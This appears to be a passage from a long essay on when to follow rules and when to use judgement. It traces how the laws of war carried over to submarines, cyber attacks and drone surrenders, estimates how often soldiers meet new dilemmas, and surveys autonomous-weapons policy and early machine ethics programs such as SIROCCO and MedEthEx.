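Even an agent with no bias can break rules too often. Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 980 cases out of 1,000. An agent who always obeys it makes 20 mistakes. Another agent uses judgement and correctly spots 15 of the 20 exceptions, but wrongly sees an exception in 5 per cent of the 980 ordinary cases, which is 49 cases. Together with the five exceptions he misses, that makes 54 mistakes. The rarer the exceptions are, the better an agent's judgement has to be to improve on obedience.

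Hare thinks people usually have too little time and information for critical thinking, and easily persuade themselves that a convenient lie is for the general good. He concludes that they should do most of their critical thinking at leisure, and hold their principles so firmly that they feel bad about breaking one even when they are right to do it. When they do think critically, they must be willing to accept the same act in every similar case, including those in which they would be the victim. For example, a driver tempted to speed because he is late has to ask whether he would accept another late driver speeding past his own children.

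The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could feel bound by a principle while regarding it as a useful device. But pilots seem to do something similar when they strictly follow checklists that they know engineers revise. A more serious difficulty is that new dilemmas often arise when there is no time to deliberate. Hare would tell a soldier under fire to stick to his principles, so Hare's answer removes much of the fresh judgement that the mixed view was supposed to provide.

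Schauer's answer is to raise the standard for breaking a rule. An agent should follow the rule unless the reasons against doing so are very strong and obvious at a glance, and shouldn't reopen the question just because breaking it seems slightly better. Suppose an agent who does this spots only 12 of the 20 exceptions, but wrongly breaks the rule just three times. He makes 11 mistakes, fewer than either of the others.

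How high to set the standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing an exception is ten times as bad as breaking the rule wrongly, the obedient agent's 20 mistakes count as 200, and the agent who freely used his own judgement does better, with 99. The same rule can also have different standards for different people. The park could let ambulance crews judge emergencies for themselves and require everyone else to ring the keeper first.

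## How the laws of war have met new weapons

Weapons change faster than treaties, so commanders often have to apply rules of war to weapons invented after the rules were written. The results give some evidence of how well written rules carry over to new weapons. A few rules have lasted more than a century, while one that diplomats drafted carefully collapsed within weeks.

### Submarines and merchant ships

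The rule on sinking merchant ships developed around surface warships. A cruiser that met an enemy merchant ship was supposed to stop it, search it and if possible take it into port. If the cruiser had to sink the ship instead, it first had to put everyone on board somewhere safe. Robertson describes the puzzle behind this rule: merchant shipping contributes a great deal to a country's war effort, yet traditional law treats the ships as civilian objects and their crews as civilians.

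Unlike a cruiser, a submarine had no spare sailors or room, and it gave up its main protection when it surfaced to search a ship. In the First World War, German submarines sank more than 5,000 Allied and neutral ships, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025), a commentary by two military law teachers.

Governments responded by explicitly applying the old rule to submarines. The Washington treaty of 1922 declared that submarines were "not under any circumstances exempt" from it (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). That treaty never came into force, but the naval powers agreed on much the same rule in London in 1930. They restated it in the London Protocol, which took effect on 6 November 1936 (UK Government, *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*).

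In *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"*, the US Navy lawyer Harbin quotes the main provision on sinking merchant ships. A warship, "whether surface vessel or submarine", may not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety. The only exceptions are ships that persistently refuse to stop or actively resist a search. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the sea and weather allow it and either land or a rescuing ship is near.

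The diplomats could have foreseen what followed. They had seen a whole war of submarine attacks, and a 1932 article from the U.S. Naval Institute had warned that an ordinary submarine could not meet the requirement in the open sea without help. On 17 October 1939, six weeks into the next war, Germany ordered its submarines to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning. The United States gave its submarines a similar order after Pearl Harbor. *Comments on Sally V. and W. Thomas Mallison's Paper*, by the Canadian military lawyer Fenrick, quotes a naval historian's remark that "the polite little law book went overboard," referring to the instructions that American crews had carried until then.

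### Dönitz at Nuremberg

After the war, the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, defended the attacks on British merchant ships with an argument from analogy. Fenrick thinks this argument was in some respects better than the tribunal's reasoning.

Lawyers already agreed that a ship sailing in an enemy convoy was actively resisting, so a submarine could sink it without warning. Kranzbühler imagined a large, fast, unarmed merchant ship escorted by a slow trawler with two guns. Under that rule, a submarine could sink the merchant ship. If the merchant ship instead carried the two guns itself and sailed without the trawler, it would be faster and at least as dangerous, so it would be strange if the law then protected it. He added that Britain had ordered its merchant ships to report submarines by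 radio so that warships and aircraft could attack them, and that even a hospital ship loses its protection if it passes on military information.

The tribunal found Dönitz not guilty over his attacks on armed British merchant ships, but it rejected a second argument, about neutral ships. Germany had declared zones at sea in which it sank whatever it found. Kranzbühler pointed out that both sides had used such zones in the previous war and that no later treaty had abolished them. The tribunal still held that sinking neutral ships there without warning broke the Protocol. Kranzbühler had stretched the same text in both arguments, and the judges had to distinguish them themselves, because nothing in its wording explains why one worked and the other failed.

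They also condemned his orders on survivors. Early in the war Dönitz told his captains not to pick anyone up, whatever the weather or the distance to land. In 1942, after Allied aircraft attacked a submarine that was rescuing people from the liner *Laconia*, he forbade them even to hand out food and water. Yet the tribunal did not count his breaches of the Protocol when it set his ten-year sentence, because the British and Americans had fought in similar ways. Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said in written answers that his submarines generally did not rescue enemy survivors if doing so meant "undue additional hazard" or kept them from their next task.

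Fenrick concludes that the Protocol, taken literally, is almost unworkable in a general war where one side has a much stronger surface fleet. Britain could obey it with little difficulty, but Germany would have had to give up its best weapon against British trade. He also notes that the drafters never defined "merchant vessel". He argues that in a general war, governments usually take so much control of their shipping that hardly any true merchant vessels remain. In a smaller war, most cargo ships carry on ordinary trade, and the Protocol should protect them fully. This reading is sensible, but it lets an attacker avoid the rule by reclassifying the target. Fenrick himself warns against a law that would let a state count its own cargo ships as merchant vessels and the enemy's as naval auxiliaries.

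### What became of the duty to rescue

The duty to help people in the water fared better. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to a conflict to take all possible measures after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked. The US Navy's handbook applies this to submarines but excuses them from rescues that would cause "undue additional hazard" or prevent them from completing their mission. In that case they should pass on the survivors' location at the first opportunity.

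This is nearly word for word what Nimitz wrote. According to the trial transcript held by Harvard Law School, the defence claimed that the German rule had been similar, and that crews were to help the shipwrecked unless doing so endangered the boat or the mission. The actual orders forbade rescue even when it was safe.

On 4 March 2026 the American submarine USS *Charlotte* torpedoed the Iranian frigate *Dena* about 20 nautical miles off Sri Lanka. Rescuers saved 32 people and recovered more than 80 bodies. Because the target was a warship, the 1936 Protocol did not apply, but the duty to rescue did. The Nightly's *US submarine torpedo attack on warship 'didn't violate international law'*, an agency report published soon afterwards, reported that legal experts were unsure whether the submarine's crew had done enough for the survivors. Just Security's *Sinking Iran's Frigate IRIS Dena and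 the Law of Naval Warfare* (2026) concluded that there had been no breach, because the *Dena* had sent a distress call and Sri Lankan rescuers were on the scene within the hour, though it acknowledged that many facts were not public. The analysis assumed that the duty binds submarines and considered only what had been feasible.

Submarines have since created another problem, this time with the rule of distinction. In 1982 the British submarine that sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* rose to periscope depth at least five times while tracking it, and fired from about one nautical mile. The Lieber Institute commentary argues that these tactics would probably be fatal against a modern anti-submarine ship. A submarine commander therefore has to identify targets by sound, often from further away, in seas full of noisy civilian traffic. Military manuals apply the same rules to submarines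 as to surface ships. That is correct, but it leaves open how sure a commander must be that the ship he hears isn't a civilian tanker.

### Cyber operations

No treaty on the conduct of war mentions computer attacks. In 2013 a group of legal experts, invited by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, published the *Tallinn Manual*, and a longer edition followed in 2017. The experts had little doubt that existing law applies to cyber operations, and the manual, which is not legally binding, sets out how they thought it applies.

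The Tallinn Manual on cyber warfare counts a cyber operation as an attack if it could reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Under this definition, hacking a dam and drowning a village is an attack on the village, just as bombing the dam would be. The computer worm Stuxnet also fits the definition easily, because it damaged Iranian centrifuges.

The law is less clear about deleting data. It forbids attacks on civilian "objects", and most of the experts thought that data is not an object because nobody can see or touch it. A minority thought that at least some data should count. If the majority is right, burning a paper archive of birth records is an attack on a civilian object, but wiping the same records from a server may not be, as long as the server still works. The International Committee of the Red Cross has objected that civilians should not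 lose protection because an office has replaced its paper files with digital ones. Governments disagree too. France said in 2019 that it regards civilian content data as protected, while Israel said in 2020 that only tangible things are objects.

This is open texture in Waismann's sense. The word "object" was adequate in 1977, and even the most careful drafters would not have thought to add that it included computer data. A more specific rule sometimes helps. The experts agreed, for example, that a hospital's medical data is protected because the law already requires armies to respect and protect medical units, but no such rule covers a bank's records.

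### Does analogy suffice?

The philosopher Randall Dipert argued in "The Ethics of Cyber Warfare" (2010) that international law and just war theory, the tradition about when and how it is right to fight, do not straightforwardly apply to cyber war. A cyber attack can gravely harm a country without killing anyone or doing lasting physical damage, and the victim may not know who did it. Dipert doubted that treaties could control such attacks. He expected a long cyber cold war and hoped that game theory would show how to limit the harm.

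George Lucas, a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, rejects this in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies* (2013). He thinks people need only apply "appropriate analogical reasoning" to work out how the known limits carry over. His first precept is that a lawful and morally justified mission does not become wrong merely because the technology changes, unless the law already bans the new weapon or the weapon is evil in itself. For example, if a country may bomb a missile factory, it may also disable the factory with a computer virus.

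Under the analogy, countries also have duties. Lucas holds that a country may use a cyber weapon only for a compelling reason, after reasonable efforts to resolve the dispute have failed, and when waiting would make matters worse. It must aim the weapon only at military targets, keep the damage proportionate to the threat, and try to spare civilians. He also argues that an army must choose the weapon that complies most closely with the law, which would mean using the virus if it could stop the factory without killing the night shift.

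This is persuasive for attacks that cause physical damage. But if an attacker erases a country's bank records, the attack resembles both burning the ledgers, which the law forbids, and an economic blockade, which the law sometimes allows. Lucas's conditions don't settle which comparison is better. An analogy also can't help with Dipert's other worry, that a government may not know who attacked it, because no rule can supply that fact.

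The two men may disagree less than they seem to. Lucas says his opponents believe that cyber conflict makes all the known laws and principles obsolete, which is a much stronger claim than that the principles do not straightforwardly apply. Besides using analogy, Lucas wants the people who build and use new weapons to write down the norms they already share, as voluntary standards, so that everyone can see what is still in dispute.

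In *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons*, Steele and Heinze suggest that a new weapon may remove something the old concepts took for granted. The difference between a war crime and an accident often depends on what the attacker intended. In 1988 the crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing almost 300 people, because they trusted a targeting computer that had mistaken it for a fighter. Steele and Heinze think that if the computer had been free to fire by itself, it might have been impossible to hold anyone morally responsible.

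Lucas answers with another analogy, to faulty products. Makers who took due care would pay compensation when a machine malfunctioned, and makers who were reckless or faked their tests would face prosecution. This deals well with careless manufacturers, but no one would be punished if everyone took care and the machine still shot down an airliner, although the law often leaves honest human mistakes unpunished too.

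### Surrender to a machine

The protection of soldiers who surrender is much older than drones. The Hague rules of 1899 forbade killing an enemy who had laid down his arms and surrendered, and Additional Protocol I repeats the protection in broader terms. Both were written for wars in which soldiers surrendered to people who could see them and take them prisoner.

In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, saw an American Pioneer drone overhead and waved white cloth at its camera. They had learned that the drone spotted targets for a battleship's guns and that shelling followed its arrival. Its operators on the ship could see that the men wanted to surrender and spared them, even though the unarmed drone couldn't take anyone prisoner.

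The war in Ukraine has made such surrenders almost routine. In late 2022 the Ukrainian armed forces published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone. In May 2023 a soldier in a trench near Bakhmut signalled to a drone that he wanted to surrender, and its operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade announced that it had captured soldiers using only drones and ground robots, and footage from early 2026 showed Russian soldiers surrendering to an armed ground robot.

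These cases show that the old protection for soldiers who surrender can work at a distance. But most of the reports come from the side that took the prisoners, which has little reason to publish surrenders that went wrong. A person was also watching through the camera, so in effect the soldiers surrendered to the operator.

How a drone operator should accept a surrender is far less clear. According to a 2007 American military log published by WikiLeaks, a helicopter crew in Iraq reported that two men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that nobody could surrender to an aircraft and that the men were still valid targets, and the crew killed them. The advice seems to conflict with the treaty's protection for people who surrender. The treaty even requires soldiers to release people they capture if conditions prevent taking them away, though it is unclear whether a man standing under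 a drone has been captured.

The same difficulty arises at sea. A warship is safe from attack if it makes a timely and unambiguous offer to surrender, for example by hauling down its flag or taking to the lifeboats, but the crew of a submerged submarine may never see the signal. Just Security mentions some reports that the submarine twice called on the *Dena* to surrender and others that it attacked without warning. It notes, however, that a warship has no duty to demand surrender before it attacks.

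Recognising surrender is harder still without a human operator. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's "Twenty Seconds to Comply" (2015) examines whether autonomous weapons could do it. Software may learn to detect raised arms or a white flag, but whether someone is surrendering depends on their intentions and the context. A man with his arms up may be giving in, waving to a friend or luring the robot closer. Armies could agree on a signal that machines can read reliably, such as a radio beacon. But a conscript without a beacon would then have no way to surrender, even though the law protects him as much as anyone.

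### Two provisions for the unforeseen

The drafters of the laws of war knew that they would miss things, and the law contains two general provisions for cases they missed. The older is the Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens, which first appeared in a Hague treaty of 1899. Under the version in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), people in cases that neither the manual nor any treaty covers remain protected by principles derived from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of the public conscience".

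The clause rules out the argument that an army may do whatever no treaty forbids, but lawyers disagree about whether it does more. Some think humanity and public conscience can make a weapon unlawful by themselves, and others think they only help in interpreting other rules. The International Court of Justice relied on the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons and described it as an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology. Yet the court could not decide whether a state could lawfully use those weapons when its survival was at stake, and the clause will not settle what a drone operator should do either.

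The second provision, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether existing law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This rule is valuable because the state must check before the weapon reaches a battlefield. Lucas suggests testing an autonomous weapon by measuring how well human soldiers obey the law in the same conditions and requiring the weapon to do at least as well.

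But each state reviews its own weapons and has no duty to publish the result. The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, conducts reviews under its own policy. A reviewer can apply only the law that exists. If the British navy had reviewed the submarine in 1900, it would very likely have approved it, since submarines can lawfully sink warships and the trouble came from how navies later used them.

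### Which rules lasted

The broad principles have carried over best. Nobody now argues that submarines or hackers may ignore the difference between soldiers and civilians, or that someone who surrenders to a drone deserves less protection than someone who surrenders to a soldier. The rule that failed was a detailed procedure. It failed because it assumed that ships had room for prisoners and because it burdened one side far more than the other.

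A detailed rule can still apply to new weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poisonous gases in war, along with "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". When German chemists discovered the first nerve agent about eleven years later, the ban plainly covered it without rewording, because it described a whole class of weapons by what they do. Germany made thousands of tons of the agent but never used it in battle, though fear of retaliation probably mattered more than the treaty. An army could also obey the ban without giving up its main way of fighting.

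The broad principles may also have lasted partly because they require so little that is specific. "All possible measures" can still apply however submarines change, because people decide in each case what was possible. In every case here, someone had to work out what the principles required, and much of that work took years. Diplomats and judges did it for submarines, legal experts did it for cyber attacks, and drone crews improvised while a frightened man waved at the camera.

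This is a problem for anyone who wants to program the laws of war into a machine. The procedure in the 1936 Protocol would be fairly easy to program, since software can check whether a ship has stopped and how far it is from land. The duty to take all possible measures to save the shipwrecked has lasted much better, but it would be very hard to program.

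## How often rules leave soldiers and weapons without an answer

Submarines and drones raised new problems for the laws of war, but new kinds of weapons don't appear often. Most soldiers spend their time on familiar work, such as searching houses, stopping cars at checkpoints and deciding whether a man with a shovel is burying a bomb or a water pipe. If the moral problems in this work mostly recur, an army can settle them in advance and teach the answers.

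### What troops in Iraq reported

In late summer 2006, the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. According to the Army news item *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), it was the first such team to examine ethical behaviour, and commanders wanted to use the results to improve training.

Arkin lists the main findings in his argument for armed robots. About 10 per cent of the troops said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it wasn't necessary. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Although the troops said they had received ethical training, 28 per cent of soldiers and 31 per cent of marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how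 to respond. That is about 370 soldiers and 139 marines, if everyone answered the question.

These numbers are large, but they don't measure how often new dilemmas occur. A soldier may not know how to respond because nobody taught him the rule. More than a quarter of soldiers and a third of marines did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear that they must not mistreat civilians, which is one of the oldest and best-known rules of war. Another soldier may know the rule and still not know what to do, because following it means reporting a friend. That dilemma is painful, but armies have long faced it.

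The survey can also err in the other direction by missing new dilemmas, because someone who meets one may feel sure how to respond. The driver who mistakes the ambulance run for an ordinary delivery and obeys the park sign, for example, would have told the survey team that he had always known what to do.

The figures also count each person who did not know what to do once, whether it happened once in a year or every day. Officials said that the study used the units exposed to the most combat, HuffPost reported, so the figures do not represent the whole army.

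The Pentagon's response suggests that it saw a gap in training. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, covered ways to improve battlefield ethics training. A later assessment of ethics training that leaders gave to their own troops gives this view some support. Afterwards, 410 of 421 soldiers said the training had made it clear how to respond towards non-combatants. The share who reported unnecessary damage to private property fell from 13.6 per cent before the training to 5 per cent after it. This comparison can't show that the training caused the fall, because the fighting may have changed as well. But if a few lessons can remove much of the uncertainty, many of the situations that caused it probably had answers already.

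### One dilemma, several descriptions

A better estimate would need a record of the dilemmas, sorted into types, with a count of how often each type recurs. Studies that do this are hard to find. The count would also depend on how the types are described, a problem that more data can't solve.

BYU Magazine's *Battlefield Ethics*, an article about an ethics guide for American special forces, describes a sniper hidden in enemy territory who sees a child holding a gun. His unit will come round the corner within minutes, and the child might shoot at them or raise the alarm. He must decide whether to fire. If the problem is simply whether someone is a lawful target, it falls under the rule of distinction and has come up in every war since the rule existed. But nobody has faced it before if the description includes the child's age, how she is holding the gun, whether the sniper could warn his unit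 by radio, and what he saw her do an hour ago.

Under the broad description, nearly every dilemma has a precedent, but the sniper gets little guidance. No earlier case matches the full description, which contains everything he needs to consider. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence website, criticises ethics training based on specific prohibitions as "too particular" for situations that are uncertain and keep changing. A more general rule would apply to more of those situations but leave more of the decision to the soldier.

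The Good-Turing estimate, a statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, shows how much this choice matters. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new type.

Suppose an army has recorded 200 dilemmas, and 30 of them are the only one of their type. The numbers in this example are invented. The estimated chance that the next dilemma will be of a new type is 30/200, or 15 per cent. If we pick one of the 200 at random and pretend it hasn't happened yet, the chance that none of the other 199 is of the same type is 30 in 200. The next dilemma should have about the same chance of being new, as long as it comes from the same sort of war.

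Now suppose that one of the 30 is the only dilemma about an armed child, and another is the only one about an armed old woman. If the army's analyst puts both under "people who don't look like fighters", neither is alone any more, and the estimate falls to 28/200, or 14 per cent. Nothing has changed on the battlefield. With more drastic changes to the types, the same 200 dilemmas can give almost any answer:

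| How the analyst sorts the 200 dilemmas | Number of types | Dilemmas alone in their type | Chance that the next is of an unseen type |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the broad rule at stake | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| By the rule and a broad class of person or object | 20 | 4 | 2% |
| By the rule and the exact kind of person or object | 60 | 30 | 15% |
| Also by place, weapon and time available | 150 | 120 | 60% |
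| By every recorded detail | 200 | 200 | 100% |

Dilemmas can reasonably be grouped into types whose members all have the same right answer for the same reason, but to do this the analyst must know which details matter morally. If the child's age makes a difference to what the sniper should do, armed children and armed old women belong in separate types. The analyst therefore needs the same moral judgement to count the dilemmas as the soldiers needed to resolve them.

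Even with sensible types, existing rules sometimes answer a dilemma of an unseen type. The first electric car at the park gate was of an unseen type, but the sign still applied to it. The estimate also fails when the war changes. A record from Iraq in 2006 would not have shown that soldiers might surrender to a drone.

A small percentage can still mean many cases. If 15 per cent of dilemmas are of unseen types and a soldier meets ten dilemmas on a tour, the chance that at least one is of an unseen type is about 80 per cent, assuming that they arise independently. At 2 per cent, the chance is about 18 per cent. Even at that lower rate, a fleet of armed drones that faced 500 dilemmas a day would meet about ten of unseen types every day, and if all the drones ran the same software, they could all make the same mistake.

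### When familiar cases are hard too

Rules can also leave people without an answer in common cases. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy at West Point sets out three difficulties in following the law of war. LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.

The first difficulty is that there are many kinds of laws. Instructions range from the very concrete, such as a parent's order to rinse your dish and put it in the dishwasher if the dishwasher is empty, to the very abstract, such as a rule to always treat people with respect, which covers countless situations. Laws tend to fall somewhere in between. Some permit, some require and some forbid, and their authority comes from different sources. Schieman says that as a child he easily saw the difference between his parents' orders and the rules of a game he had chosen to play. A programmer has to spell out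 that difference in commands so concrete that running an ordinary computer can take 100 million lines of them.

The second difficulty comes from changes in meaning. Additional Protocol I requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. This rule could be very strict or hardly restrict anyone, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. What people call reasonable depends on social norms, which vary between communities. Schieman's instructions to his son raise the same problem. When he tells his son not to hit people, he probably means that the boy should never hit anyone who isn't physically harming him, and even that leaves out a good deal.

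Finally, nobody can apply one law without considering the others. Schieman's best example is vehicles in counter-insurgency wars. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that display a red cross or red crescent. Rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to attack unmarked civilian vehicles, including some that seemed to be collecting the wounded, because insurgents used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a fight. Schieman accepts that these attacks had a legal justification. But the vehicles may have been doing the same work that the red cross protects, and a wounded man inside may be out of the fight and have protection of his own. The soldier has to work out how these laws fit together while the vehicle is driving away.

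All of these difficulties can arise in familiar situations. The unmarked car was a common sight, and every flight near a town raises the question of which precautions are reasonable. A count of new dilemmas would therefore underestimate how often soldiers have to use judgement, even if the analyst chose the types of dilemma carefully.

Still, an army can work on a recurring problem before the next soldier meets it. The Hague rules of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", but what that includes is far from obvious. In 1956 a US Army manual stated that the rule prohibited assassination and putting a price on an enemy's head. After that, an American soldier who wondered about a bounty could look it up. An army could write similar guidance for the unmarked cars, at least roughly. Defining "reasonable" in advance is much harder, because the facts that determine it are different on every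 flight.

Schieman considers the objection that a machine doesn't need to understand or follow rules, because a commander may want only a weapon that acts in accordance with the law. He has some sympathy with this, but points out that people comply with countless rules by accident. While typing his paper, for example, he was complying with a possible rule that required him to wear shoes at his computer. Similarly, a machine trained on examples of lawful attacks might comply with the ban on targeting civilians in every example, yet have learned only that it should usually spare them.

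The difference would show only in a case unlike the examples. Schieman argues that trained systems do well on cases between known ones and badly on cases beyond them, and he doubts that a machine could extend the law to new cases without representing it explicitly. His first point judged the technology of the time, and he allows that progress may come sooner than anyone expects. If he is right, though, mere compliance is good enough only where cases recur.

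### The Arkin test

People who favour armed robots can reply that soldiers aren't very good at this either. Lucas proposes that an autonomous weapon should obey the law at least as well as human soldiers "performing similar tasks under similar circumstances", and he calls this the "Arkin test". The name is modelled on the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't distinguish its behaviour from a human's. He says his test measures compliance with the law, not moral judgement, because in his view nobody needs a weapon to be ethical as long as it is safe, reliable and lawful.

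This is a sensible standard for recurring cases, and the Iraq survey suggests that human soldiers don't set a very high benchmark. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information into what they already expect, which he thinks contributed to the American warship's attack on the Iranian airliner in 1988. He says robots need not have this weakness. Robots need not feel fear or fatigue, but a program that classifies each case by its resemblance to old ones can make much the same mistake.

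The test can include unfamiliar cases but doesn't have to. Lucas compares the machine with humans in "similar" circumstances, meaning similar to the machine's own. Testers can make those circumstances as strange as they like, but Lucas doesn't require them to resemble everything the weapon will meet after it passes. Testers also need a record of how people behave in the same situations, and they are most likely to have one for situations that people have often been in.

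Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that soldiers choose lawfully in 90 per cent of familiar cases and 80 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while a robot does so in 97 per cent of familiar cases and only 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones. The robot does better in a test made up of familiar cases. It also does better in a real war if 2 per cent of the cases are unfamiliar, choosing lawfully about 96 per cent of the time against about 90 per cent for the soldiers. If 15 per cent are unfamiliar, the soldiers do slightly better, with 88.5 per cent against 87. The two are equal when about 12 per cent are unfamiliar.

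So the test can't replace an estimate of how common unfamiliar cases are. It does help with the description problem, because "unfamiliar" now has a practical meaning for each machine. Testers can leave one kind of case out of a robot's training, such as all cases involving children, and then measure how much worse the robot does on that kind. If it does no worse, they needn't argue about whether armed children are a separate type. They can also put soldiers through the same odd scenarios to get a fair benchmark. But they can't test robots or soldiers on a situation nobody has thought of.

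### What policy asks of human judgement

Governments unwilling to trust a test can insist that a person stays involved. The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. It was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human involvement, as well as less independent ones.

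Designers must allow the people in charge of a weapon to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when it uses force, according to the Department of Defense's summary of the directive. The weapon must also have performed well under realistic conditions, and the people who use it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The original version of the directive, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of a failure that leads a weapon to hit something its operators did not mean to attack.

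Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version makes clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. This is a fair criticism, though the vagueness has the same advantage as "all possible measures" in the duty to rescue survivors at sea. Requiring an operator to approve every shot would be much clearer but would make little sense for a ship's gun that has seconds to stop an incoming missile.

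CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to have become public by late November. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) had argued for a modest update, when people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant.

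In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets and now anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the doctrine, the Pentagon acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official said that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

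In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Putting the directive's phrase into law would make it harder for a later administration to drop the requirement. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't explain what such judgment would look like.

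International talks have produced even less. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva in November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a year of negotiations on a binding agreement. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting formal negotiations, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

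About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that, after negotiating all night, the members agreed early on 21 November to work towards an accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. The existing law of war still applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifically requires a person to judge each attack.

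In new dilemmas, the timing of that judgement matters a great deal. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). If the operator's judgement ends at activation, he can allow only for situations he has already thought of, much like whoever wrote the park sign. For example, a commander may launch a weapon at dawn after thinking carefully about every convoy he knows of. If one of those convoys agrees to surrender at ten o'clock, the weapon could still attack it at noon unless somebody is watching and can call off the attack.

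## What early machine ethics systems did with unseen cases

In the 2000s and early 2010s, several researchers built programs that used people's answers to past moral problems to deal with new ones, and tested them on unseen cases. Language models have since displaced most of these programs. In their survey of the field, *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers describing 48 machines with some explicit ethics in them. Many of these programs are small enough for a reader to follow a case from start to finish and see exactly where the program goes wrong.

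### SIROCCO

A board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, answers questions about engineers' conduct. Its published decisions cite the provisions of the society's code that it considers relevant, and often its own earlier decisions. Bruce McLaren used these decisions to build SIROCCO, which he described in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003).

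Before SIROCCO could analyze a case, a person had to rewrite it in a restricted language as an ordered list of events. The events might be that an engineer inspects a block of flats, finds that it could collapse, and tells the owner, who asks him to keep quiet. SIROCCO searched for stored cases with similar events and listed the code provisions and past decisions most likely to matter.

The code's wording was too general to help much with this search, since a duty to protect public safety doesn't mention flats or owners. McLaren therefore also recorded which facts the board had linked to each provision when applying it. If the board had once connected public safety with a client who hid a dangerous defect, SIROCCO could use that link when another client hid one.

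McLaren tested SIROCCO by comparing its suggestions for new cases with what the board had cited. It did better than a program that searched the full text of the cases and a version of itself without the recorded links. The second comparison is more informative because only the links differed. It suggests, as defenders of precedent claim, that past decisions contain information about new cases that the wording of a rule lacks.

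But McLaren tested only whether SIROCCO found the right material, because it didn't make decisions. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes it as a fairly pure form of casuistry that makes no judgements. SIROCCO might remind the engineer of his duties to protect the public and to keep a client's confidences, but he would still have to decide whether to warn the tenants. Leaving the decision to him limits the damage from a bad suggestion, since he can ignore an irrelevant provision, but he is less likely to notice that a relevant one is missing.

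### MedEthEx

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted programs that would give an answer. With Chris Armen they built MedEthEx, which dealt with one kind of medical dilemma, in which a patient has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties are relevant to the choice: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harming him, and to do him good.

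Anderson, Anderson and Armen found that these duties could combine in 18 ways. They gave the program experts' answers to four training cases, and it produced a principle that covered the rest. Under this principle, the health worker should try again only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either harm him or deprive him of a great benefit.

MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules consistent with all the examples. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) recommends the method for ethics because it needs few examples and people can read the rules it produces.

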